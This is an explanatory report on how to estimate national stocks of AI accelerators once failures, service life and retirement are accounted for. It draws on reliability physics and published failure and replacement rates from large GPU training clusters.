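# Failure rates, service life and retirement of AI accelerators in counts of national chip stocks

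## What does a count of a state's AI accelerators have to include?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, running thousands of multiplications at once. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese design. The number of accelerators in a country limits how much AI its companies and government can train and run, so research groups and public bodies try to estimate it. They usually start with the number of chips made or sold. To estimate how many remain, they also need to know how many have failed, worn out or been scrapped, which is much harder to find out.

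### Chip, board, server, rack

An accelerator does its computing on a piece of silicon called the logic die. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die in the same package and feed it data. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware, includes the die, the memory, the packaging and each chip's own board in its estimates of an accelerator's production cost. It leaves out host processors, network switches, storage and cooling, which belong to the server or the building.

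Few buyers install a single package. NVIDIA offers the H100, its main accelerator of 2023 and 2024, in servers that hold four or eight. It linked its older A100s in groups in much the same way (NVIDIA, 2020). The newer Blackwell chips mostly go into racks of 72, with one ordinary processor for every two accelerators, according to Epoch AI.

This layout determines what an owner discards when one part fails. If a memory stack inside the package breaks beyond repair, the working die beside it is lost too. A dead fan or power supply can take a whole server offline, but it doesn't reduce the number of accelerators in the stock. An owner who pulls an eight-chip board because of one bad chip also takes seven good ones out of use. Those seven are lost for good if the owner scraps the board instead of repairing it.

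A count has to define its unit, because "GPU" can mean a package or one of the dies inside it. In late 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Blackwell shipments outside China at six million GPUs. Epoch AI worked out that he was counting dies. Each Blackwell package has two, so the figure was three million packages, the usual unit.

### The stock equation

A stock is all the accelerators that a state or company holds at a given date. It changes from one year to the next by simple bookkeeping:

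chips held now = chips held before + chips made or bought − chips sold abroad − chips failed beyond repair − chips scrapped or destroyed

Suppose a state starts the year with 1,000,000 accelerators, makes or imports 400,000, sells 20,000 abroad, loses 30,000 to irreparable faults and shreds 10,000. It ends the year with 1,340,000. The 40,000 chips that failed for good or were shredded are its attrition, the permanent loss of chips from the stock. A sale between two companies inside the country doesn't change the total, and neither does a completed warranty return (RMA), in which the maker takes back a faulty unit and sends a working one. An analyst who subtracts the faulty unit has to add the replacement, but an estimate based on sales will leave it out because the replacement brings the maker no new revenue.

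Additions to the stock are easier to count than removals because sales leave records. NVIDIA publishes its revenue from AI computing every quarter, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips. This gave about 4.3 million chips through October 2025 for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, compared with the 4 million that Huang announced. Production data offer a second source, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the dies, packaging and memory that chipmakers used each quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also use monthly import data, but they treat their separate figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because they can verify only some of those systems.

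Failed and retired chips are hard to count because they generate no invoice, usually cross no border, and give their owners little reason to report them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, on the grounds that sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the total. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the computing power in NVIDIA's chips does subtract failures, but it calculates them from an assumed distribution of lifespans rather than a tally of dead chips. Epoch AI also acknowledges that clusters going offline are harder to track than clusters starting up, so a second-hand chip that reappears in a new data centre may be counted twice. The argument from sales growth is reasonable for the world as a whole, but weaker for any state whose purchases have slowed, because old chips make up a larger share of its stock.

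### Which chips still count as held

At any moment an accelerator is in one of several conditions, and only some of them take it out of the stock.

| Condition | In the stock? |
|---|---|
| Running | Yes |
| Spare, ready to replace a faulty unit | Yes |
| Awaiting repair | Yes, until someone judges it beyond repair |
| Stored, whether new or retired | Yes |
| Stripped for parts | Only if the package is whole and can still work |
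| Destroyed | No |

Whether the hardware in the fifth row counts depends on what the owner removed. Accelerators taken out of an old server are still part of the stock, but an accelerator stripped of its memory is not.

Retirement, an owner's decision to take a chip out of use, does not by itself lower the count of a state's chips. The chip goes from running to stored, and may later go to a new owner. Most published figures fall between the number of chips sold and the number running. Epoch AI aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, which may not be online yet. When Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 accelerators had "landed", Epoch AI was unsure whether the company meant delivered or operating.

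A count for a state also has to settle whether it covers chips on the state's territory or chips that its companies own or rent elsewhere, and then apply the same rule to losses. This question arises even for chips in storage. The newsletter writer Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 NVIDIA H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. If the report is right, some company already has those chips, but no count of chips at work includes them. The question also arises in running data centres, because most developers of the most advanced AI models do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI notes in its data on chip owners.

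### Four kinds of life

People who disagree about how long accelerators last are often talking about different things. Physical life is how long a chip can still work. Service life is how long an owner keeps it in use. Economic life is how long the chip earns more than it costs to run or, on a stricter test, more than a replacement would earn using the same space and power. Accounting life, which company filings call "useful life", is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts.

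A hypothetical A100 bought in January 2021 costs $12,500, the middle of the range that Epoch AI estimates for the following two years. Its owner spreads the cost over five years, so the chip loses $2,500 of book value a year and reaches zero at the end of 2025. Those five years are the chip's accounting life, which the owner set before anyone knew how the chip would fare.

The chip trains large models for its first four years. That would be typical, since Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* puts earlier generations' time in frontier training at roughly four years. In 2025 the owner moves the chip to inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model, and in mid-2026 unplugs it to make room for newer hardware. This ends a service life of five and a half years with this owner. A second service life begins when a university buys the chip and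 switches it on.

By the stricter of two tests, the A100's economic life ended before its owner switched it off. NVIDIA cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which its B200, a Blackwell chip, produced a million tokens of text for about $0.02, compared with $0.09 on an H100. NVIDIA has newer chips to sell, and the two tests ran on different software. But an A100 is even slower than an H100, and in a building short of power, its slot was worth more than the chip. By the looser test, the A100's economic life lasts as long as its work brings in more than its electricity and upkeep cost, which at the university might be until 2029.

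The chip leaves the stock only in 2031, when a memory fault that no one can repair ends its physical life after ten years. In December 2026 it was worth nothing in its first owner's accounts and had already been retired once, but it was still part of the state's stock. If the first owner had sold it abroad instead, the stock would have fallen by one in the year of the sale, even though the chip still worked.

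### Failure rates and survival curves

Three measures describe how chips fail. The annual failure rate is the share of chips expected to fail in a year. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is total operating time divided by the number of failures. A survival curve gives the share of chips still working at each age. The stock equation uses the survival curve to multiply each year's additions by the share that survives to their present age, then adds up the results. This total doesn't account for chips sold abroad or scrapped in working order.

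MTBF is the easiest of these to misread. In 2024 engineers at Meta reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. That is about 2,420 chip-years of operation, and dividing by 268 gives an MTBF of nine years. This is equivalent to about 11 failures a year for every 100 chips, for as long as the rate holds. It does not mean that a chip wears out after nine years. By the same division, a town of young adults where one person in a thousand dies each year has an MTBF of a thousand years. H100s first shipped in late 2022, so none of these chips was two years old, and 54 days of data cannot show what happens to them at eight or ten.

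The two readings lead to very different survival curves. The middle column below assumes that the one-in-nine rate stays constant and that every failure is permanent. The right-hand column assumes that lifespans follow a bell curve centered on nine years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

| Age in years | Constant rate, MTBF of nine years | Lifespans centred on nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | almost 100% |
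| 3 | 72% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 57% | 99.6% |
| 9 | 37% | 50% |
| 12 | 26% | 2% |

In one test of its NVIDIA estimate, Epoch AI converted a failure rate into a lifespan by using the bell curve with a nine-year mean. At five years, the two columns differ by more than 40 percentage points. Both are probably wrong, because the failure rate of most hardware changes with age.

Epoch AI also notes that the failures behind the nine-year figure did not necessarily permanently disable the chip, so it treats nine years as a lower bound on lifespan. A fault that stops a training run may clear after a restart or repair. The 11% rate therefore covers all failures, but only permanent ones belong in the stock equation. Measured rates of permanent failure are lower than 11%.

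### Weighting chips by speed

A bare count gives a chip from 2017 the same weight as a chip from 2023. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, weighting each by its computing speed relative to one H100. Speeds here are for 16-bit numbers, in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second).

| Accelerator | Dense 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 teraFLOPS | 0.13 |
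| A100 | 312 teraFLOPS | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989 teraFLOPS | 1 |

"Dense" matters because NVIDIA often advertises a higher speed that the chip reaches only by skipping zeros in specially prepared data (sparsity). For the A100, NVIDIA lists both figures, 312 and 624. The H100 product page gives only the higher one, 1,979, so the table uses half of that, 989. The V100 predates the feature, and NVIDIA (2019) lists one speed for each version, 125 for the one that fits server boards and 112 for the plug-in card. Dividing the A100's dense 312 by the H100's 1,979 would give 0.16 and make every A100 look half as powerful as it is.

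Epoch AI's sales database uses 8-bit speeds instead. This doesn't change the A100's weight, because its dense 8-bit speed of 624 is also 0.32 of the H100's. The V100's data sheet lists no 8-bit speed, which is one reason to prefer the 16-bit measure for old chips. Both measures base the weights on specifications, but performance on real workloads also depends on memory and the links between chips.

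Weighting chips by computing power changes how much a loss matters. A state with 100,000 each of V100s, A100s and H100s holds 300,000 accelerators, or about 145,000 H100-equivalents. If it scrapped every V100, it would lose a third of its chips but only 9% of its computing power.

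## Why do accelerators fail, and which failures are permanent?

The failure rate of most electronics follows a "bathtub curve" with age, starting high, falling to a long flat stretch, and rising steeply at the end.

The high failure rate at the start comes from manufacturing. Makers test their chips before sale, but some defective ones pass, and others have a weak spot that fails only in real use. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists these two problems and ageing as the three origins of permanent faults in GPUs. Buyers screen for early defects too. One cloud platform puts newly installed machines through stress tests and a short training run whose correct results are known, and tests a machine again whenever a customer hands it back (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*).

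In the flat stretch, scattered accidents and leftover defects cause failures at a roughly steady rate. An MTBF describes only this phase well. In the third phase, wear-out, accumulated damage pushes more and more chips below the performance they need to work.

Nobody has yet measured when wear-out begins for the newest accelerators. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a review of how chips age, puts the sharp rise in failures after 7 to 10 years of operation for chips in general. The oldest H100s are about four years old and the oldest A100s about six and a half, so neither has reached that range. Wear-out could come earlier for these accelerators, because ageing gets worse with smaller transistors, higher temperatures and higher voltages.

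### Heat, voltage and load

Heat speeds up most kinds of damage. Engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius relation, which comes from chemistry:

rate of damage = A × exp(−E / kT)

T is the temperature in kelvin, and k is the Boltzmann constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy, the energy needed to set off the damaging process, and A is a constant that depends on the material. Dividing the rate at one temperature by the rate at another removes A. Take a chip that runs at 80 °C instead of 70 °C, or 353.15 K instead of 343.15 K. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the value in Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations*, the result is:

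speed-up = exp[(0.7 / 0.00008617) × (1/343.15 − 1/353.15)] = exp(0.67) ≈ 1.95

Electronics Cooling (2017) discusses an engineers' rule of thumb that a 10 °C rise in temperature halves a component's life. Damage that takes ten years at 70 °C would then take about five at 80 °C. The actual effect depends on the activation energy of the damage process. At 0.3 electronvolts, the same rise speeds up damage by only a third, while at 1.2 electronvolts it triples the rate.

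An analyst can use the Arrhenius relation to judge whether a hot data centre ages its chips faster than a cool one, but not to predict the year they will fail. According to Electronics Cooling's *We still have a headache with Arrhenius* (2001), an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the activation energy at 60 °C changes the predicted mean time to failure by a factor of more than 30. The same error has much less effect on a comparison of two temperatures, changing the 1.95 in the example above to 1.78 or 2.15.

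In metal migration, current pushes metal atoms along a wire in the chip until a gap opens or a lump of metal touches the next wire. Under Black's equation, the usual formula, mean time to failure is inversely proportional to current density raised to a power, which Babu and colleagues give as 1 to 2 for copper. Doubling the current therefore cuts the wire's expected life to between a quarter and a half of what it was. The activation energy is high, at 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts, so a temperature rise of ten degrees Celsius shortens expected life by a further factor of two to three. A higher voltage or a heavier load raises both the current and the temperature.

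Transistors age in two main ways. A steady voltage on a transistor's gate, the terminal that switches it, traps electric charge in the insulating layer below. Part of this damage heals when the voltage is removed. Switching between 0 and 1 can also drive high-energy electrons into the layer, causing permanent damage. A chip that is powered on but idle still ages through charge trapping, while a busy chip ages in both ways. Heat and higher voltage make charge trapping much worse. Charge trapping also slows with time. In recent models, the damage grows with time to the power of 0.17, so under constant conditions about half of the first ten years' damage occurs in the first two months.

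Transistors switch more slowly as they age, until some calculation no longer finishes within one tick of the chip's clock. Raising the voltage restores the speed but also speeds up ageing. In *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated ten years of ageing in the multiplying circuits of an AI chip. At a constant 0.90 volts, ageing raised the voltage needed to switch one type of transistor by 73 millivolts. When the controller kept raising the supply voltage to maintain speed, the increase was 105 millivolts. The simulation assumed 25 °C and an older manufacturing process than the H100's, so the figures would differ for a real accelerator, but raising the voltage would still speed up ageing. An owner could avoid raising the voltage by running an old chip at a lower clock speed.

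The insulating layer can also break down completely. Voltage across it creates defects one by one until they form a conducting path. Current leaks through the path and heats it, which creates more defects, and eventually the layer permanently stops insulating. Voltage matters most, but heat speeds up the process, and a heavy load adds heat.

Changes in temperature damage solder and package joints more than steady heat does, and voltage has little direct effect on them. Silicon expands by about three parts per million per degree, and the material it sits on expands several times as much, so each warm-up and cool-down strains the joints between them and cracks slowly grow. By the usual rule for solder, doubling the temperature swing cuts the number of cycles a joint survives to about a quarter. Running a chip at full load for months may therefore damage its joints less than letting it heat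 and cool with every job.

Accelerators can also fail because of ordinary power parts and connectors. An accelerator draws hundreds of amps at around one volt, and the parts that regulate this supply age faster when they are hot or run close to their voltage limits. The heat in a connector rises with the square of the current, so a loose contact that is harmless at light load can burn at full load. A defect in one type of small part can disable a large fleet, as a defective resistor did on the American supercomputer Titan.

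### From a bad memory cell to a warranty return

Each cell of high-bandwidth memory stores a bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory must refresh it many times a second. Heat speeds up the leak, and a heavily loaded logic die heats the memory beside it. Roark, in *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, a guide for customers of the cloud company Crusoe, lists manufacturing variation, accumulated electrical stress and cosmic rays as causes of memory errors. Higher voltage adds to the electrical stress. A cosmic ray usually flips a bit once without damaging the cell, but a degraded cell is likely to fail again.

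The memory stores check bits alongside the data, which let the hardware correct a single wrong bit without interrupting work. If two bits are wrong, the hardware can detect the error but not correct it, and the program using that data usually crashes. On the A100 and H100, NVIDIA's driver then immediately takes the affected page of memory out of use, and other programs keep running (NVIDIA, 2023).

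At the next reset, the hardware permanently replaces the bad row of memory cells with a spare. On Crusoe's machines, according to Roark, this requires a full power cycle of the server. The GPU then has its full memory again.

Each bank of a GPU's memory has eight spare rows to replace bad ones. An example in NVIDIA's note has 640 banks, and so 5,120 spares, but the GPU can make at most 512 replacements. It sets a failure flag if a bank needs a ninth replacement, if an already replaced row goes bad again, or if it needs another replacement after the 512th. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, that flag qualifies the GPU for a warranty return once NVIDIA's diagnostic software has confirmed it. A GPU can therefore qualify with nine bad rows in the same bank, even if the rest of its memory works.

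Some newer GPUs can also disable or replace a faulty memory channel. On certain Hopper GPUs, the diagnostics run before a return can permanently switch off the channel, after which the GPU works normally. NVIDIA introduced this partly to avoid unnecessary returns. Some Blackwell GPUs have spare channels. After two row replacements in the same bank, the GPU responds to the next uncorrectable error there by switching to a spare channel if one is available, according to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*.

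NVIDIA has also changed its return criteria for the smaller memories on the logic die. In 2023 a GPU qualified for return after more than four uncorrectable errors over its life. NVIDIA explained that background radiation causes a few such errors even in healthy chips. The current policy counts errors within each bank, and the limit is four or two depending on how the hardware protects that memory. Five errors in five different banks would have met the old criterion but not the new one. The number of warranty returns may therefore differ between years even if chips fail at the same rate.

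### Which faults need a new part

Most faults first appear as an error code in the server's logs. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* gives a remedy for each of the common codes, and many of these remedies don't require replacing a part. The last column of the table follows from the stock equation.

| Fault | First remedy | Does the stock lose a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error confined to one program | Restart the program, reset the GPU later | No |
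| Memory error that may affect other programs | Reset the GPU or reboot the server | No, if the error clears |
| Faulty link between GPUs | Check the connection and reseat it if needed | No, if the link recovers |
| GPU no longer visible to the server | Take the server out of use and investigate | Only if the GPU is at fault and beyond repair |
| No usable spare memory rows | Run diagnostics, then return the GPU | Only if nobody repairs or replaces it |

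A GPU that its server no longer detects may not be faulty. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support guide from a server builder, lists motherboards, slots and power supplies among the parts that can make a GPU look dead. Before returning a card, NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) tells owners to check the power cables, reseat the card, try a working card in the same server, and try the suspect card in another.

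If the GPU itself is at fault, the server's design determines how many other GPUs are removed with it. In one Dell server, a technician can remove a single failed H100 with its heatsink. For the A100, Dell also has a procedure for replacing the whole baseboard. The new board comes with eight GPUs, and Dell instructs technicians not to remove any from the old one, so the working GPUs are replaced along with the failed one.

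Newer systems vary too. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex* covers removing the board with all its GPUs attached, possibly for a warranty return, while its *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* requires removing every GPU first. For racks of the later GB300, Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* cover replacing a compute tray but not an individual GPU. Each tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs, according to Lenovo Press.

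If the repair centre is abroad, the working chips on a returned board leave the country too. The national stock recovers only if replacements arrive, which depends on the warranty and on any export controls.

### Chips that give wrong answers

Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts it at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that chipmakers used to worry about. Meta doesn't give a time period, so this is not an annual failure rate. Some devices fail Meta's checks only after months of use, so it tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

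A permanent defect can cause errors that seem temporary. Tyagi and colleagues explain that a partly degraded transistor or wire may delay a signal only at certain voltages or clock speeds. The chip can then pass a test after a reboot and fail again under load, so a log may record several temporary errors that all come from one permanent defect.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. About 25,000 cases led to silent errors, and 28,000 to a hang or an error that the hardware detected. Only 1% of the wrong values were impossible results such as infinity, which software often checks for. About half were zeros, which can easily pass as real answers. The researchers chose faults that the test programs could reach, so the split may be different in working data centres.

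Ma and colleagues studied 15 real machines that had failed the cloud platform's checks, some after passing at first. They compared the same training run on each one and on a healthy machine. In one experiment, three of the faulty machines made no errors, while the worst got nearly 3% of values wrong in one type of calculation. Most of the faulty machines could still fine-tune a model about as well as a healthy one. On a few, the model's error rate jumped during training, which in some cases ruined the model.

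A company that finds such a chip will usually retire it. If the fault appears only at high clock speeds, the chip may still compute correctly at a lower speed, so a less demanding owner could use it.

### What repair can restore

Customers can replace very few parts themselves in NVIDIA's newest systems. For the DGX GB200, these are the power supplies, the module that manages them, and the storage drives. NVIDIA tells owners to arrange a return for any other faulty component, and they may get a different unit back. If NVIDIA then repairs the faulty unit and sends it to another customer, a chip that the first owner recorded as failed is back in use elsewhere.

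A well-equipped repair shop can replace fans, connectors and power parts, and can sometimes move a working package to another board. It can't repair broken wiring or insulation inside the logic die, or swap out the memory stacks as it could the memory modules of an ordinary computer.

An accelerator that is beyond repair can still supply parts. If one has a dead logic die and another has a burnt-out power regulator, a technician can move the good regulator from the first to the second and get one working accelerator from two failed ones. An analyst who subtracted both from the stock would undercount it by one.

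## How many chips do large training clusters lose in a year?

The best public records of accelerator failures come from companies that train large AI models. In most large training runs, thousands of GPUs work in step, so a fault in one stops the whole job until it restarts from its last saved state. Engineers log each stop and look for the cause, but they seldom publish what became of the faulty chip. Most annual rates taken from these logs are therefore based on interruptions or error messages, only some of which led to a chip's removal from the stock.

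### Four rates from one training run

Meta had 268 GPU failures in 54 days while training the largest version of Llama 3, its main language model of 2024, on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times in that period. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for tasks such as firmware upgrades, and the paper sorts the other 419 by cause. Dividing those counts by the run's 2,420 chip-years gives four different annual rates for the same GPUs.

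| Events counted | Number | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty GPU" | 148 | 6 |
| "Faulty GPU" and high-bandwidth memory | 220 | 9 |
| All GPU faults | 268 | 11 |
| All unexpected interruptions | 419 | 17 |

"Faulty GPU" is the entry most likely to include dead chips, but it could also cover GPUs that worked again after a reset. Memory faults add three events per 100 GPUs, though spare memory rows can repair many of them. The 268 GPU faults also include problems with the smaller memories on the logic die, the processor that manages the GPU, and cooling. The rate of 17 also counts 54 software bugs and 35 faults in network switches and cables, so it isn't a GPU failure rate.

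Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses all 419 interruptions to calculate that an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours, or six years. That suits an article about how often training jobs stop, since a bad cable also stops a job. But the figure is a poor guide to how long a GPU lasts, because it includes failures of other parts.

The Llama 3 table also contains an error. It lists "faulty GPU" as the cause of 148 of 419 unexpected interruptions, which is 35.3%, but gives the share as 30.1%. The percentage is more likely to be wrong than the count, because the counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only 94.9%. The same error affects the paper's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions, since the counts give 64%. If the correct count were instead 126, which would match the printed 30.1%, the lowest annual rate would be 5 per 100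 GPUs rather than 6.

None of the four rates measures the share of GPUs that broke permanently. The run needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the other interruptions. Automation can move a job to a spare server and leave the faulty one for a technician, so some GPUs may have broken permanently even in the interruptions it handled.

Earlier runs had higher rates. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of training methods, reports that the team training the BLOOM language model had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, or 14 to 27 a year for every 100 GPUs. When Meta trained its OPT model on 992 A100s, it recorded more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, from hardware and other causes. At that pace, each GPU would account for more than one interruption a year on average. No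 owner was replacing its whole cluster every year, so a rate like this can't be used as an attrition rate.

### Fewer GPU faults in a larger job

Meta has since published figures for a job with twice as many GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Meta's H100 servers hold eight GPUs each, so the annual rate is:

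2.3 ÷ 1,000 × 365 ÷ 8 = 0.105 interruptions per GPU

That is about 10 for every 100 GPUs, compared with 17 in the Llama 3 run. At the lower rate, the 678 interruptions in the paper's table of causes would have occurred over a little more than ten weeks. The table below gives annual rates for both sets of causes.

| Cause | Interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job | Per 100 GPUs a year | Llama 3 run, per 100 GPUs a year |
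|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 155 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 1.9 | No separate entry |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| GPU computing faults | 50 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Software bugs | 48 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical errors | 37 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Smaller memories on the logic die | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 197 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| All causes | 678 | 10.5 | 17.3 |

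Faults in the GPUs' memory, computing circuits and cooling caused 214 interruptions, or 3.3 a year for every 100 GPUs. There were also 122 faults in PCIe, the connection that links GPUs, network cards and storage drives to the rest of a server. Some of these were in GPUs, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher. If all of them were, the rate would be 5.2.

GPU computing faults fell the most, from 6.1 to 0.8, if the two papers use the category in the same way. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific types of failure and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a GPU prevents it from interrupting the job again, but the GPU still needs to be repaired or replaced. Some of the fall in interruptions may therefore have come from taking more GPUs out of service. An interruption rate also isn't a strict upper limit on losses, because a GPU that fails a health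 check between jobs never appears in a training run's log, even if its owner scraps it.

### A failure every 18 minutes

In the same paper, Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes. That is one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, or 29 a year for every 100 GPUs, nearly three times the rate in the 32,000-GPU job.

Cluster size doesn't explain the difference. A larger cluster fails more often because it has more parts, but its failure rate per GPU should stay the same. At the per-GPU rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes.

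| Source of the rate | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-GPU job | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| Llama 3 run | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's planning figures for 72-GPU racks | 38,000 | 23 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 18 minutes |

In *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, another team at Meta (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) calculates how many spare GPUs a large cluster needs. Their racks have 36 trays with two GPUs each. They assume that a tray fails once every 20,000 hours on average, that a fault affecting the whole rack occurs once every 10,000 hours, and that the average repair takes 24 hours. Trays also contain parts other than the GPUs that can fail. Such a short repair time is more consistent with a reset or a swapped part than with a GPU's return to its maker. These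 are modelling assumptions, so they support the 18-minute figure only by showing that Meta's planners expect rates of that order.

Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the gap. They call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. They tested the full system once, briefly, on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. A cluster spread across buildings needs long network links, and a faulty link can stop the job without harming any GPU. A newly assembled cluster would also have more early defects than one whose operators had already isolated the bad GPUs, but failures from those defects would become less frequent over time.

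The choice of rate also affects the paper's main argument, that Meta needs a new way to recover from failures. With the usual method, a cluster of this size loses ten minutes to each failure. If failures came every 18 minutes, that would leave 44% of the time for training, and the new method would raise this to 80%. If they came every 50 minutes, the usual method would already reach 80%. The rate from the 32,000-GPU job is the better starting point for estimating attrition, because it comes with a count of interruptions and their causes.

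### Few machines cause many of the failures

A training log can record the same defective hardware many times. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced all 37 interruptions from silent data corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. If each server had one bad GPU, there were about five interruptions per bad GPU.

A smaller cluster of Blackwell chips shows a similar concentration. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 63 servers with 504 B200s, which a group of companies used in late 2025 to train the language model Solar Open. Operators could exclude a server from a training session if it failed, slowed down or seemed likely to cause trouble. Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Operators repeatedly excluded two of the three because they were slow. A slow GPU holds up every other GPU in a synchronised job, but it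 could still do useful work on its own.

Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, and error codes identified ten of them as GPU failures. Those ten amount to 13 a year per 100 GPUs, close to the Llama 3 rate for all GPU faults. With so few events, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from 6 to 24. Five of the ten were errors in the links between GPUs, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that dropped off their server's internal connection, and one was a GPU whose management processor stopped responding. The standard first remedy for all ten is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

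The cluster accumulated only 76 GPU-years, too few to measure permanent loss. At a permanent failure rate of 1% a year, we would expect less than one dead GPU. Its failures do show that Blackwell GPUs can have a double-digit annual rate of reported failures even when every failure is of a type that a restart, reset or reboot may clear.

Meta's engineers found the same pattern on older chips. They tracked two research clusters for 11 months, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. The clusters had about 24,000 A100s between them, according to Lablup. Some defective servers, which the engineers called "lemons", caused repeated failures. Removing a lemon can prevent many interruptions and means losing only a few GPUs, or none if the fault is in another part.

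Staff also swapped GPUs about three times as often in one of the two clusters as in the other. Both clusters belonged to the same company and used the same type of chip, so a rate from one cluster can be wrong by a factor of three even when applied to a similar one. Heavier workloads may explain some of the difference. Swaps are a better indicator of permanent losses than interruptions are, but a swapped GPU may be repaired and returned to use.

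### How often a restart is enough

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, distinguishes failures after which training can resume on the same GPUs from those that first require the hardware to be reset, repaired or replaced. It cites two studies. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training software resolved 73%.

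Subtracting these shares from an interruption rate doesn't give the number of dead chips. If 22.7% of the Llama 3 run's GPU faults had needed only a restart, the remaining rate would be 8.6 per 100 GPUs a year, and if 73% had, it would be 3.0. But *Leto* puts a GPU that needs a reset in the same category as one that needs replacing, so both results would still include many working chips. The two studies also cover failures of all kinds, and software failures may be easier to clear than GPU faults.

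### The Delta study counts replacements

The most useful evidence comes from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, because its operators recorded how many GPUs they replaced. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers 448 of Delta's A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues searched the system logs for serious GPU errors and counted repeated messages from the same GPU within a few seconds as one error.

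| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days of operation | 895 | 146 |
| GPU-years | 1,099 | 243 |
| Serious errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Serious errors per GPU-year | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per 100 GPUs a year | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The A100s had about 3,700 serious errors for each GPU that staff replaced. More than a quarter of those errors came from the processor that manages the GPU. These usually made the GPU unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server, and one put a server out of use for 23 hours. The H100s had only three such errors. Cui and colleagues attribute the low number to the closer integration of processor and GPU in Delta's newer machines and to better driver software. A driver change can therefore greatly reduce an error rate without changing how many chips die.

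Staff replaced four A100s, all of which had failed to start up, and two H100s, both after memory faults. The H100s averaged one uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 GPU-hours, compared with one every 283,271 for the A100s. Most of that difference comes from capacity, since Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory each and its A100s have 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was about a quarter shorter on the H100s.

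Over the 146 days, the H100s had about 24 uncorrectable memory errors. In eight cases, the GPU could not replace the bad memory row because it had no usable spare left. The A100s had no such case in 895 days. If each of the eight cases was on a different GPU, that would be 3.3 GPUs a year for every 100 H100s. The number may be smaller, because one GPU can report the problem repeatedly. Delta's staff replace GPUs that do, and they replaced only two H100s for memory faults.

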